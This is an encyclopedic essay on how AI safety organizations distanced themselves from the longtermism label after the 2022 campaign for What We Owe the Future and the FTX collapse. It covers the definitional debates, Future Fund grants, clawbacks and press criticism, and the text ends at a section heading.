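# How AI safety separated itself from longtermism after What We Owe the Future and the FTX collapse

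## AI safety, effective altruism and longtermism before August 2022

AI safety is work to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over AI systems and human extinction. It developed alongside effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others, and longtermism, the view that making the distant future go better should be one of today's main moral concerns. In August 2022, the publicity campaign for *What We Owe the Future*, a book by the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, made longtermism the public name for a set of causes that included AI safety. Three months later, the crypto exchange FTX, whose founder was longtermism's best-known new donor, went bankrupt. AI safety funders, organizations and companies then began presenting their work under other names. This section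 describes what the earlier names covered, so that readers can judge whether anything besides the names changed.

### What the terms cover

The name "effective altruism" dates from 3 December 2011, when seventeen people involved in founding the Centre for Effective Altruism chose it. In *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, MacAskill (2019) describes effective altruism as a project that includes no claim about how much anyone must give up, and argues that this makes it consistent with any moral view. Effective altruism also leaves the choice of causes open, so someone who gives a tenth of her income to buy malaria nets and never thinks about the far future is an effective altruist but not a longtermist.

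MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism" in October 2017 for the view that effects on the long-term future matter most when choosing what to do. He later renamed that view "strong longtermism" and used "longtermism" for the weaker claim that the long-term future is one important priority. He made the change partly because he expected many people to accept the weaker claim but resist the stronger one.

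The argument for strong longtermism is largely arithmetic. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, start from the number of people who may yet live, and Thornley's *Summary* of their paper sets out the calculation. If humanity has even a 0.1% chance of lasting the billion years until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, at ten billion lives a century, the expected number of future people is 100 trillion. If space settlement or digital minds are possible too, Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴. Tiny changes in the risk of extinction then outweigh nearly everything else. They estimate that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut the risk of extinction this century by about one in 2.2 million. With 10²⁴ future lives at stake, that is about 200 million extra lives for every $100, while the best charities that help people now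 save about 0.025 lives for the same money. The other main way they see to influence the far future is through AI. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, could shape everything that comes after it, so they think its values matter even to someone who sees no loss in future people never being born.

An existential risk (x-risk) is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential. A global catastrophic risk (GCR) is a risk of very large worldwide harm, whether or not humanity could recover. A pandemic that killed half of humanity would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt, even if that took many millennia. The probabilities of the two kinds of catastrophe can differ widely. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, cite the Oxford philosopher Toby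 Ord, who puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war in the next hundred years at about 5% and the existential risk from nuclear war at about one in a thousand.

Definitions of "global catastrophe" and "existential risk" vary, which makes the terms easy to confuse. Shulman and Thornley count only events that kill at least five billion people as global catastrophes, so a pandemic that killed half of humanity would not qualify. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, quoted in Pielke's *Global Existential Risks* (2024), limits "existential risk" to human extinction. Ord's definition also includes a permanent collapse of civilization that leaves some people alive.

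People can work on AI safety without accepting longtermism. Shulman and Thornley base their case for AI safety work on the interests of people alive today. They combine Ord's estimates for the next century (10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, 5% for full-scale nuclear war) into a risk of at least 17%, which they spread evenly over the decades. On these assumptions, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a disaster within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. A civil servant who believed this would have strong reason to fund AI safety research, even without a view about the far future.

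The argument depends heavily on the 10% figure, though, and Shulman and Thornley admit that the AI estimates are the most speculative. Suppose someone thinks that a billion dollars of research would have a one in 100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. Thornley's summary uses this case to illustrate the charge of fanaticism, the complaint that strong longtermists chase tiny probabilities of enormous value. At such low odds, the case for the research rests largely on the size of the future. The probability of disaster is therefore a crux, meaning that changing one's mind about it would change what one does. The higher it is, the less the case for AI safety depends on longtermism.

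### How the three became linked

A small number of people, many of them in Oxford, connected AI safety, effective altruism and longtermism. By 2006 Ord was collaborating with Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who had founded the university's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 and studied the risks of advanced AI there. Ord and MacAskill then started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities, and both were among the seventeen people who named effective altruism. By 2019 Ord, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a Berkeley group that works on AI risk) and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy were among those who had endorsed MacAskill's definition of the movement.

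Open Philanthropy mattered because it advised Good Ventures, a foundation with potential assets of $14 billion that was giving away more than $200 million a year on effective altruist principles. MacAskill's list of the movement's achievements for 2016 included bed nets that protected 6.5 million children from malaria and a significant push to make technical AI safety a mainstream part of machine learning research. AI safety also had other patrons. The philosopher Alice Crary, a hostile critic of this circle, points to the Future of Life Institute, which received $14 million from Elon Musk and, in 2021, $650 million from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Vitalik Buterin.

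Crary has given two accounts of the origins of longtermism. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Crary (2023) calls it an outgrowth of effective altruism, which had begun with global poverty and factory farming. In *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, Crary (2026) says that longtermism came before effective altruism and originated in Silicon Valley. She supports the later account by tracing the people involved. In the 1990s, Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, both belonged to an email list of "Extropians", who hoped that technology would carry humans beyond their biological limits. Bostrom coined "existential risk" in 2002. Yudkowsky used the phrase "effective altruism" in a blog post in 2007, four years before the Oxford group adopted it, and Ord was active on one of Yudkowsky's blogs by 2009.

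Others have also disputed the view that effective altruism began as a poverty charity and took up AI later. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, treats the belief that the movement is about global poverty as a common misunderstanding. *Why haven’t we seen a promising longtermist intervention yet?*, an essay on the movement's own forum, traces concern for far-future lives back to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). It does not count work on existential risk as a new longtermist idea, because people in effective altruism already knew of it before 2017.

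The dates support Crary's later account of the ideas. Her further claim that effective altruism itself stemmed from discussions about AI is weaker, because it relies on what Ord "would have been aware of" from reading a blog. This is evidence that he knew of those discussions, but it doesn't show that worries about AI led to a pledge to help the global poor.

By all accounts, the word "longtermism" arrived late. People had worried about AI for well over a decade before they had the word, and they were usually called "people interested in x-risk reduction". An organization that dropped "longtermism" after 2022 and spoke of existential risk again was returning to an older vocabulary, so this was not a break with the past. That vocabulary was already tied to the long-term argument. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) had argued that reducing existential risk should come before every other goal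 because of the enormous number of possible future lives.

By 2021, Open Philanthropy's management structure placed AI risk under longtermism. In *Open Philanthropy’s New Co-CEO*, Karnofsky announced that Alexander Berger would become co-CEO alongside him, with each reporting directly to the board, and that they would divide their responsibilities between "longtermism" and "Global Health and Wellbeing". Karnofsky kept the risks of advanced AI, biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and efforts to increase the number of people working to safeguard the long-run future. Berger took global health and development, scientific research, farm animal welfare and criminal justice reform, among other causes.

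Staff on the longtermist side judged a grant roughly by how much it "raises the probability of a very long-lasting, positive future", while staff on Berger's side judged it by how much it added to health or wellbeing worldwide. Karnofsky conceded that evidence for longtermist grants was often thin and that some of their key premises might not become clear for decades. Berger's team gave more weight to track records and expected recognizable results within about ten years. Open Philanthropy, whose labels would change again after 2022, filed AI safety grants under longtermism. The subject of AI did not require this, since someone who accepted Shulman and Thornley's figures could have defended the grants in Berger's terms, as a way of saving the lives of people already born.

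### Telling a new name from a new policy

When an AI safety organization repositions itself, five things can change:

1. the words it uses in public;
2. the reasons its people act on;
3. what it funds, or what work it does with the money;
4. who pays for it, works in it and governs it;
5. its decisions on questions where longtermism and its rivals disagree.

A change in wording alone is cosmetic. In a small example from Karnofsky's announcement, Open Philanthropy gave Berger's portfolio a new label for the same causes. It dropped the old term, "near-termist", partly because the term wrongly suggested that the work placed no value on future generations.

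Public arguments are poor evidence of the reasons behind them. Shulman and Thornley explicitly advise longtermists to argue from standard cost-benefit analysis in politics, because voters would never accept the burdens that a strong longtermist policy would impose on them. A longtermist following this advice and a former longtermist could therefore publish the same policy paper. Budgets and staff lists are harder to fake, but they change for many reasons. A funder may double its AI grants because AI has advanced, or halve them because its donor has lost money, without changing its moral views.

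Decisions that longtermists and their rivals should make differently are better evidence. The speed of AI development is the clearest case, and Bostrom has written on both sides of it. In *Astronomical Waste* he reasons as a total utilitarian, for whom every additional happy life adds to the good. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay would lose only a tiny fraction of the future's potential value, while extinction would lose all of it. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

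*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) counts only people who already exist. It supposes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, if medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97%. Even if success added only 20 years per person, the same calculation would justify a risk of up to one in three. When the model allows developers to make AI safer by waiting, the best delay is usually still months or a few years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow.

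Bostrom hasn't necessarily changed sides, even though ten million years and a few years differ so sharply. When he introduced *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he warned that he had set the impersonal perspective aside, and that other factors would affect which timeline is best all things considered. But the contrast suggests a sign to look for in AI developers. If a developer had truly replaced concern for the far future with concern for people alive now, and expected AI to lengthen their lives greatly, it should become more willing to hurry.

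A strong longtermist government might also build self-sustaining refuges, perhaps deep underground, and train their residents to restart civilization after a catastrophe while keeping them permanently isolated from everyone else. These would do little for most people alive today. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should build refuges only to the extent that present citizens are willing to pay for them.

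Such choices are rare, because the views agree on most of what AI safety organizations do. Shulman and Thornley, for example, describe a ten-year American programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion, with up to $10 billion of it for AI safety and governance. If the programme lowered the risk of global catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, and with a steep discount because the benefit comes late, that is worth $646 billion. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans already alive. Both a strong longtermist and a person indifferent to the unborn would therefore support the programme, and Shulman and Thornley think a policy along these lines would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong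 longtermist one.

Even a decision of the right kind can have a different reason from the one it suggests. A company may speed up because patients cannot wait or because of its competitors. A foundation that refuses to fund a refuge may have stopped caring about the year 3000, or it may doubt that the refuge would work. The decision is weak evidence without a record of the alternatives and why people rejected them, which organizations seldom publish.

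## The 2022 campaign for longtermism and the early objections to the name

### Promoting *What We Owe the Future*

The campaign began on 30 March 2022, nearly five months before the book came out, with a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. In *Announcing What We Owe The Future*, MacAskill (2022) told readers who already shared the book's outlook that he wanted to use the launch as a "springboard for wider promotion of longtermism". He hoped the book would do for future generations what Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* had done for animals. He wanted it to make the *New York Times* bestseller list so that journalists would talk about the idea, and he needed pre-orders to get it there.

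The newspaper counts pre-orders as first-week sales, so months of orders can put a book on the bestseller list as soon as it is published. MacAskill cited a 2004 study in which appearing on the list raised a book's first-year sales by 13 or 14% on average, and by 57% for first-time authors. Booksellers also use pre-orders to decide how many copies to stock. MacAskill feared that Amazon and Barnes & Noble would see "just another philosophy book", order too few copies and run out, as they had with Bostrom's *Superintelligence* after Elon Musk tweeted about it. He asked supporters to buy the hardcover instead of the Kindle edition, invited bulk orders of 20 or more, and promised video calls to eight buyers chosen at random. His team planned a second drive, aimed at the general public, for mid-June.

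MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) came out in the United States on 16 August and in Britain on 1 September. It got the cover of *Time*, *The New Yorker* ran a 10,000-word profile of MacAskill, and he appeared on *The Daily Show*. Musk called longtermism "a close match for my philosophy". By 23 September one supporter had counted 21 podcast appearances, 32 articles and 8 other items. MacAskill wrote several of the articles himself, including essays for the *New York Times*, *The Atlantic*, *Foreign Affairs* and the BBC. The count is a fair guide to how widely the word spread but a poor one to how people received it, since it includes hostile reviews and gives no audience figures. The pre-order plan seems to have worked, because booksellers advertise the book as an instant *New York Times* bestseller.

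In *Book Review* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander joked that if the point of a book is to have a public relations campaign, then MacAskill is "the greatest English writer since Shakespeare". He attributed the publicity for *What We Owe the Future* to effective altruism, which was rich and well organized and had set out to make "longtermism" a word that everyone knew.

Nobody outside the campaign seems to know what it cost. The $10 million figure in circulation comes from Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian who is one of longtermism's fiercest critics. Torres (2022), in *What “longtermism” gets wrong about climate change*, put the book's promotional budget at roughly that amount. In another article, Torres cited an anonymous person with direct knowledge of the matter for a weaker claim, that MacAskill's team had "floated" $10 million as a ceiling, partly because of support from Dustin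 Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and major funder of effective altruism. That doesn't show the team spent that much. The same person said that one publicity firm received $12,000 a month. A sceptic on the Forum calculated that spending $10 million at this rate would take nearly 140 firms working for six months, though the calculation leaves out advertising and bulk purchases of the book.

In the article with the $10 million figure, Torres also alleged that MacAskill had never consulted five of the climate experts he thanked in the book. Halstead (2022), in *A letter to the Bulletin of Atomic Scientists*, replied for the book's research team, saying it had consulted four of the five and credited the other by mistake. The letter is a reason for caution about the article, but it doesn't mention the budget, so it isn't evidence about the $10 million figure.

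Open Philanthropy recommended $80,500 for an essay contest about *What We Owe the Future*. It also recommended $75,617 through an American charity and $37,128 through its British counterpart to repay student groups that bought copies. These three grants total $193,245. According to Good Ventures' *Centre for Effective Altruism support for The Precipice*, $38,350 went to promoting Toby Ord's earlier book on existential risk, about a fifth as much. The three grants don't cover the publicity firms or anything the publisher spent, so the campaign cost more than their total, but the exact figure cannot be established.

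### The case for saying "existential risk"

Almost seven weeks before MacAskill's announcement, Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, argued that newcomers didn't need to hear about the far future. *Simplify EA pitches to “holy shit, x-risk”* (Nanda, 2022), dated 11 February, reduced the case to two claims: AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, and biological threats such as engineered pandemics have at least a 0.1% chance. His own estimate for AI was 10–20%. He thought either claim, if true, would justify working on the problem under most reasonable moral views.

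Nanda offered himself as an example of someone who worked full-time on AI safety without really thinking of himself as a longtermist. He was sceptical of total utilitarianism and had some sympathy for person-affecting views, which hold roughly that an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone. He also cared more about people alive now than about the distant future. None of this made an important difference to his work. Meanwhile, introductory courses on effective altruism were asking newcomers to accept strong longtermism, or the equal value of future people, on top of an already strange claim about AI, and each extra premise was another point at which they might drop out.

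One Forum reader objected that a danger's size is not enough, because there must also be work that reduces it, and many people in the field thought that careless work on AI or pandemics would make things worse. The same reader doubted that the pitch would move someone who already had an important and neglected problem to work on, such as factory farming. Another thought that Nanda had conceded too much by calling climate change and global poverty justifiable priorities in his caveats. If longtermism is needed to show that AI is the *most* important problem, and not just a very important one, then the philosophy matters for recruitment after all. Nanda replied that most such disagreements were about facts, and that the moral ones could wait until later in the conversation. That is reasonable advice about what to say first, but it doesn't quite answer the objection, because his two percentages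 show that AI deserves serious effort without showing that it deserves more than anything else.

In April, Alexander (2022) made a similar case against the name itself in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*. He began by noting how quickly the name was spreading, with a Long-Term Future Fund, an FTX Future Fund and soon MacAskill's book. But he argued that AI, the central example of a longtermist cause, might not be a long-term problem. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. If AI of that kind went wrong, it could kill anyone then under about 50, along with everyone they knew. The usual pitch opened by asking whether a descendant in the year 30,000 matters as much as you do. Alexander didn't deny that it does, but he thought the question was an inefficient way to get people worried about something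 that might kill them fairly soon. He made the same argument about pandemics and nuclear war, since the average project that longtermist funds supported in those areas aimed at disasters in the next 10 to 30 years.

He then asked whether longtermists ever reach different conclusions from thoughtful people with shorter horizons. He thought they did, but rarely. A longtermist might pay to raise economic growth by 0.01% a year, because the gain compounds over centuries, or might try to shift a civilization's values gradually. He seldom saw longtermists do either, except where they expected results before advanced AI changed everything.

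He also gave an example in which the two views lead to different choices. A donor can either rescue a billion people from poverty for certain or take a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives, and someone who counts only the living has no reason to prefer either. A longtermist also counts the generations that would never be born after the war, and so chooses the chance to prevent it.

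Alexander admitted that he had included the guaranteed rescue of a billion people just to make the numbers work. In a more realistic case, a project would have a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse. Counting only present lives, that chance is worth about 7,000 lives, which the best global health charities could save for about $30 million. Longtermists and people who count only present lives would disagree about a project that cost more than that for the same reduction in risk. Alexander doubted that longtermists were asking anyone to fund such projects, because nobody can reliably calculate probabilities that small and $30 million should buy much more safety.

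Alexander concluded that philosophers whose real motive was the far future should say so, and that everyone else should talk about existential risk. Listeners would then not have to accept a disputed moral theory first, and critics could less easily accuse the speaker of neglecting people who suffer today. They would instead argue about whether there really is a high chance that everyone will die soon, which he thought was the argument worth having. His case depends on the danger coming soon and, like Shulman and Thornley's case for AI safety, on its probability being high.

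### MacAskill's reply

MacAskill replied in the comments under Alexander's post shortly before the book came out, after the first profiles and reviews had appeared. He wanted to promote both "existential risk" and "longtermism", see which caught on with which people, and refine whatever did. He wrote that even similar audiences, such as the listeners of two highbrow podcasts, could respond very differently to the same message, so it was easy to guess wrong without testing.

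MacAskill had some data from Rethink Priorities, a research group within effective altruism that had tested messages on the educated public. By his account, longtermism and existential risk did about equally well, while "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" did best, both a fair way ahead of "existential risk". When the researchers asked how much governments should prepare for each of about ten dangers, AI came last, though MacAskill didn't think this meant much. He had also seen people on Twitter dismiss AI risk as a hobby of "tech bros" or a doomsday cult. He thought AI accounted for the large majority of existential risk, and believed most people working on existential risk agreed, so a campaign about it would be a campaign about AI, whereas longtermism might reach people who stop listening when someone predicts the end of the world.

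This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Two of the three messages that did best were warnings, one about threats to humanity's long-term future and the other about the odds that the listener's children or grandchildren would face a disaster. Alexander could have cited both in support of his view. Only the third was simply about a good future for later generations.

MacAskill's better argument was about what people do after a message has persuaded them. Someone who cuts down on meat for their health may eat less beef and more chicken, which doesn't help chickens. Similarly, someone who joins the cause only because AI might kill them soon may lose interest if AI progress slows. They may care little about a future in which AI obeys its makers and permanently locks in bad values. Or they may weigh what they personally stand to gain and want AI sooner, if safe AI could give people now alive something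 like blissful digital immortality and the risk looks small by comparison. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* made a similar calculation in 2026.

MacAskill worried that new wording would bring in new people, who would in time make different decisions. Alexander was relying on the two camps to keep wanting the same things, at least until AI transformed the world. MacAskill called that agreement "very fragile". It could break down as more money came in or the evidence changed.

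One reader, still unconvinced, wrote that people have to accept the arguments about AI before they can work on AI risk, and that people who accept those arguments seldom need longtermism as well. A campaign that starts with longtermism has to persuade people of both longtermism and the arguments about AI.

### Reviews that treated the book as marketing

Critics outside the movement were more interested in whether the book was candid. In *Selling "longtermism"*, published by *Salon* on 10 September, Torres (2022) accused MacAskill of offering the public a softened doctrine. Torres had good evidence for this, mainly the 2019 forum post in which MacAskill had explained his choice of the weaker definition. He had written that it would attract policymakers and business leaders, and that if the public accepted it, "we'd achieve most of what we want to achieve".

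Torres's other main piece of evidence is weaker. Greaves and MacAskill had written that the Milky Way could one day hold some 10⁴⁵ digital people, yet the book doesn't mention such populations. When a Reddit user asked about this, MacAskill said that he had wanted to discuss digital minds but had run out of space. Torres guessed that MacAskill really feared the idea would sound too weird. That may be true, but Torres's only evidence was the movement's general habit of worrying about its image.

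Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, and his colleague Lorenzo Manuali pressed the same charge in a review that they finished after FTX had collapsed. Reich had sat for six years on the board of GiveWell, which rates charities by how much good they do per dollar. *The Long, Long, Long Run* argues that if MacAskill believes strong longtermism, he holds a radical view that few readers would accept, and that if he believes only that future people matter a good deal, he is repeating common sense, which needs no new "ism". Reich and Manuali concluded that he had chosen the second version for the sake of the brand. An early draft of MacAskill's paper with Greaves on strong longtermism had said that one could often ignore everything that happens in the first 100 or even 1,000 years. They later cut the passage because, MacAskill told a reporter, they feared it was misleading.

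Reich and Manuali passed over a reason that MacAskill had given in his reply to Alexander. He was more confident of the weaker claim, and he thought that in the world as it is, the stronger one usually supports the same actions. An author can honestly prefer to defend the claim he is surer of, even if it also sells better. MacAskill also did not completely conceal the stronger view, since an appendix to the book sets the two side by side, as Reich and Manuali acknowledge.

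The other half of Reich and Manuali's dilemma mattered more for AI safety. They argued that concern for the present generation and the near future is enough to justify the book's advice about AI and engineered pandemics. They credited longtermists, but not longtermism itself, with drawing attention to these dangers. They thought the philosophy had been misleadingly promoted, but their position was close to that of Nanda, who worked on AI safety and thought longtermism was irrelevant.

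The journalist Matthew Yglesias was a friendlier reader, but the campaign confused him. In *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, Yglesias (2022) admitted that he too had presented worries about AI as a philosophical claim about time horizons, but after the book and the surge of coverage he no longer saw why. People worried about AI were saying that current AI research had a significant chance of causing human extinction within 20 to 40 years. He thought this was a very controversial factual claim, but that adding that we should try hard to prevent extinction made it no more controversial. He imagined someone who investigates a bed-net programme and discovers a new malaria parasite that is likely to wipe out humanity within the lifetimes of people alive today. That person would have to convince the world that the parasite was real, but would not have to explain the theory of charity that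 led to the discovery.

Yglesias knew of the forecaster Eli Lifland's objection that putting existential risk ahead of other causes does depend on counting future people. Yglesias thought that few people ever face such an all-or-nothing choice. The campaign prompted him to write. The FTX scandal can't have, because he published while Bankman-Fried was still funding the movement.

By then, people who used the name had been disputing it for months. Nanda's post came out six months before the book, and Alexander's came out four months before it. In May someone posted an essay on the Forum called *Against "longtermist" as an identity*, and in July Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy raised related doubts in a memo. On 31 August, two weeks after the American launch, a Forum user wrote that "effective altruism" was no longer the right name for the movement either. These objections all came before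 FTX went bankrupt in November.

The case for dropping the label was therefore complete before the campaign reached its peak, and it did not depend on FTX. Nanda and Alexander thought that "longtermism" was a poor way to persuade people of something urgent, not that it was disreputable. Still, there is little sign that organizations were about to change their names. While Torres and Yglesias were writing, MacAskill was telling readers who asked where to donate about the Longtermism Fund, a new fund that Giving What We Can had set up for these causes.

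## The FTX collapse and the damage to AI safety organizations

### Bankman-Fried and the Future Fund

In the autumn of 2022, effective altruists expected longtermist causes to receive several hundred million dollars a year more than they eventually did, because of one donor, Sam Bankman-Fried. He had founded the crypto exchange FTX and the trading firm Alameda Research, and he told journalists that he had gone into finance only because of "earning to give", the movement's advice to take a highly paid job and donate the money. He had promised to give away his entire fortune, which *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022) put at more than $22 billion at one point.

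Bankman-Fried's longtermist giving went through the Future Fund, which opened on 28 February 2022. FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) says its staff planned to distribute at least $100 million that year. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher, ran the fund, and MacAskill advised it. The fund's description of itself, preserved in Cypherhunter's *Future Fund*, names Bankman-Fried as the main funder and three of his business associates as the other major contributors, so the fund had no other major contributor to rely on if FTX failed.

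By the end of June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, according to *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022). AI accounted for 76 of them, worth about $20 million, or 15% of the money. Effective altruism ($34 million) and work on biological risks and recovery from catastrophes ($30 million) each received more.

The fund gave money away in three ways. Its staff chose some recipients, and they also held an open call that drew more than 1,700 applications. Through "regranting", the fund gave more than 100 outsiders budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars, and usually approved their choices within 72 hours.

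| Method | All grants | All money | AI grants | AI money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | 60 | $11 million |
| Open call | 69 | $27 million | 15 | $5 million |
| Chosen by staff | 25 | $73 million | 1 | about $4 million |

The AI figures in the last row are the AI totals minus the other two rows. Most of the AI grants came through regranting, and many were small. More than 20 university students received between $3,000 and $20,000 each for summer research, mainly on AI safety. A few grants were much larger. The nonprofit research lab Ought received $5 million to build Elicit, an AI research assistant, in the hope that people could supervise an AI better by checking each step of its work. The mathematician Lionel Levine received $1.5 million for research at Cornell University on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

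The fund's total had reached $160 million by 1 September. An estimate from its public database puts the AI safety share at about $32 million by August, and the *New York Times* gave a similar figure of $30 million. According to *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*, the newspaper also counted more than $530 million that FTX and its associates had given or promised to over 70 AI-related organizations. But $500 million of that bought shares in one company, Anthropic, so AI safety charities depended on Bankman-Fried far less than the $530 million figure suggests.

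### The resignation

In early November the news site CoinDesk reported that Alameda's balance sheet relied heavily on FTT, a token FTX had created. The token's price fell, customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and FTX could not pay them. Reynolds (2022) reported in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* that Bankman-Fried had lost nearly 94% of his wealth. The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and a year later a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

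Beckstead, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Avital Balwit, Ketan Ramakrishnan and MacAskill signed the resignation letter. They wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that had funded the grants. They expected the fund to be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. Though they no longer worked there, they gave grantees an email address and offered to answer questions as private individuals.

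MacAskill said on Twitter that Bankman-Fried had deceived him, and that anyone who had committed fraud had "entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community". But Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune financed Open Philanthropy, wrote that effective altruism had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's behaviour or given him a convenient rationalization for it, and that either was bad.

The comments under the letter on the Effective Altruism Forum made matters worse. Several people who had worked at Alameda in its first months described a mass departure of staff in 2018. One said he had told a handful of people at the time that Bankman-Fried belonged in a jail cell. He also said others had spoken to leaders of the movement. Another former employee disputed parts of this account and saw no "elaborate conspiracy". Nobody in the exchange claimed the movement's leaders had known of the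 later fraud.

One commenter said that almost everyone he talked to had told him to assume that Bankman-Fried lied more than most people. He still accepted a Future Fund grant for his organization, Lightcone, partly because this left more of other donors' money for other projects. The trustees of Our World in Data, a British research group, turned down the fund's offer of $7.5 million after making their own checks.

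### Lost grants and repayments

The collapse left grantees without money they had been promised. The American Bankruptcy Institute relayed a count of at least 20 researchers at top universities with grants of more than $100,000 each. University projects had received more than $13 million in total. Daily Nous' *Cryptocurrency Chaos Affects Academic Grants* (2022) warned philosophers that projects on AI, effective altruism and humanity's long-term prospects were at risk. Universities can often support researchers for a few months after a grant fails, but people who had left jobs to retrain in AI safety on Future Fund grants had no such protection.

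Grantees who had already received their money might have to give it back. When a company goes bankrupt in the United States, its estate (the managers and lawyers who collect its assets to pay its creditors) can sue to recover certain earlier payments, a process known as clawback. Payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing are especially vulnerable, which for FTX meant those made after mid-August 2022. FTX's estate recovered about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits. Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to repay about $27 million, the amount it had received from FTX in 2022. Nover reported in *Hard Numbers* that the estate also looked into recovering the $6.5 million FTX had given to the Center for AI Safety.

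The estate had until November 2024 to bring such claims, so for two years a small organization holding FTX money could not be sure it was free to spend it. A grantee in New Zealand pointed out that the limit there was six years, although he doubted that FTX's lawyers would pursue a small grant across the Pacific. Another grantee waited for the deadline to pass and then donated the whole sum to global poverty charities.

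The largest loss was expected funding that nobody had yet promised to anyone. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* estimates this loss at several hundred million dollars a year across all the movement's causes. If the total was $300 million and AI had kept its 15% share, AI safety would have lost $45 million a year, about as much as Open Philanthropy spent on it in 2023. This estimate is rough, because Bankman-Fried might have changed his priorities and a crypto fortune was never a secure source of income.

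The remaining funders could not easily make up the difference. Open Philanthropy planned to raise its total giving from $650 million to $700 million in 2023, but that had to cover malaria and farm animals as well as AI. In September 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund, which specializes in small grants to individuals, forecast a shortfall of $450,000 a month over the next six months, partly because of FTX and partly because Open Philanthropy had changed its arrangements with the fund. The largest AI safety funder after Open Philanthropy was the Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, which spent about $30 million on AI safety in 2023. An organization looking for a large new grant after the collapse thus had few places to apply, and how Open Philanthropy described its causes mattered more.

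### The press and Timnit Gebru's essay

Journalists quickly connected the scandal to AI. On 15 November, the *Fortune* journalist Jeremy Kahn wrote in *Why Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research* that AI safety might suffer along with effective altruism, because there could be a lot less money and students disillusioned with effective altruism might not enter the field (Kahn, 2022). He also wrote that many researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were effective altruists or shared the movement's view of AI. This associated the scandal with laboratories that had never received a grant from Bankman-Fried.

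Kahn explained in *Fortune* that researchers generally used "AI safety" for efforts to stop a future, very powerful AI from destroying humanity. Work on racist software or wrongful arrests was called "AI ethics", and relations between the two camps were bitter. Kahn thought the split was unhelpful, since both groups were trying to make AI systems do what people want. But he reported that many people in AI ethics would be quite happy to see money and talent leave AI safety.

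Timnit Gebru, one of the best-known researchers in AI ethics, founded her own research institute after Google forced her out in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. On 30 November 2022, Wired published her essay *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*. She described effective altruism as an overwhelmingly white and male group, based largely in Oxford and Silicon Valley, that had gained "alarming levels of influence". She wrote that people were examining the movement because of Bankman-Fried but had paid less attention to its hold on AI research. She argued that the movement was driving a race to spread harmful systems, "ironically in the name of 'AI safety.'"

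Gebru argues that AI safety's money and people speed up the technology they warn about. The FTX scandal gave her an occasion to make this argument and a larger audience. But the argument would apply equally to an organization with no ties to Bankman-Fried, and changing names doesn't answer it. Critics had also attacked this circle before the bankruptcy, as Torres did in *Salon* in September. From November, they could begin an attack on AI safety with a crime that had just been widely reported.

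In its filings with Britain's charity regulator, the Centre for Effective Altruism had listed the loss of major donors and damage to its reputation as separate risks, and both happened in the same week. At an event in Oxford on Monday 14 November, its head of communications declined to answer Kahn's questions. A crisis public relations firm later referred Kahn to a statement on the charity's website.

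### How much the reputation of effective altruism suffered

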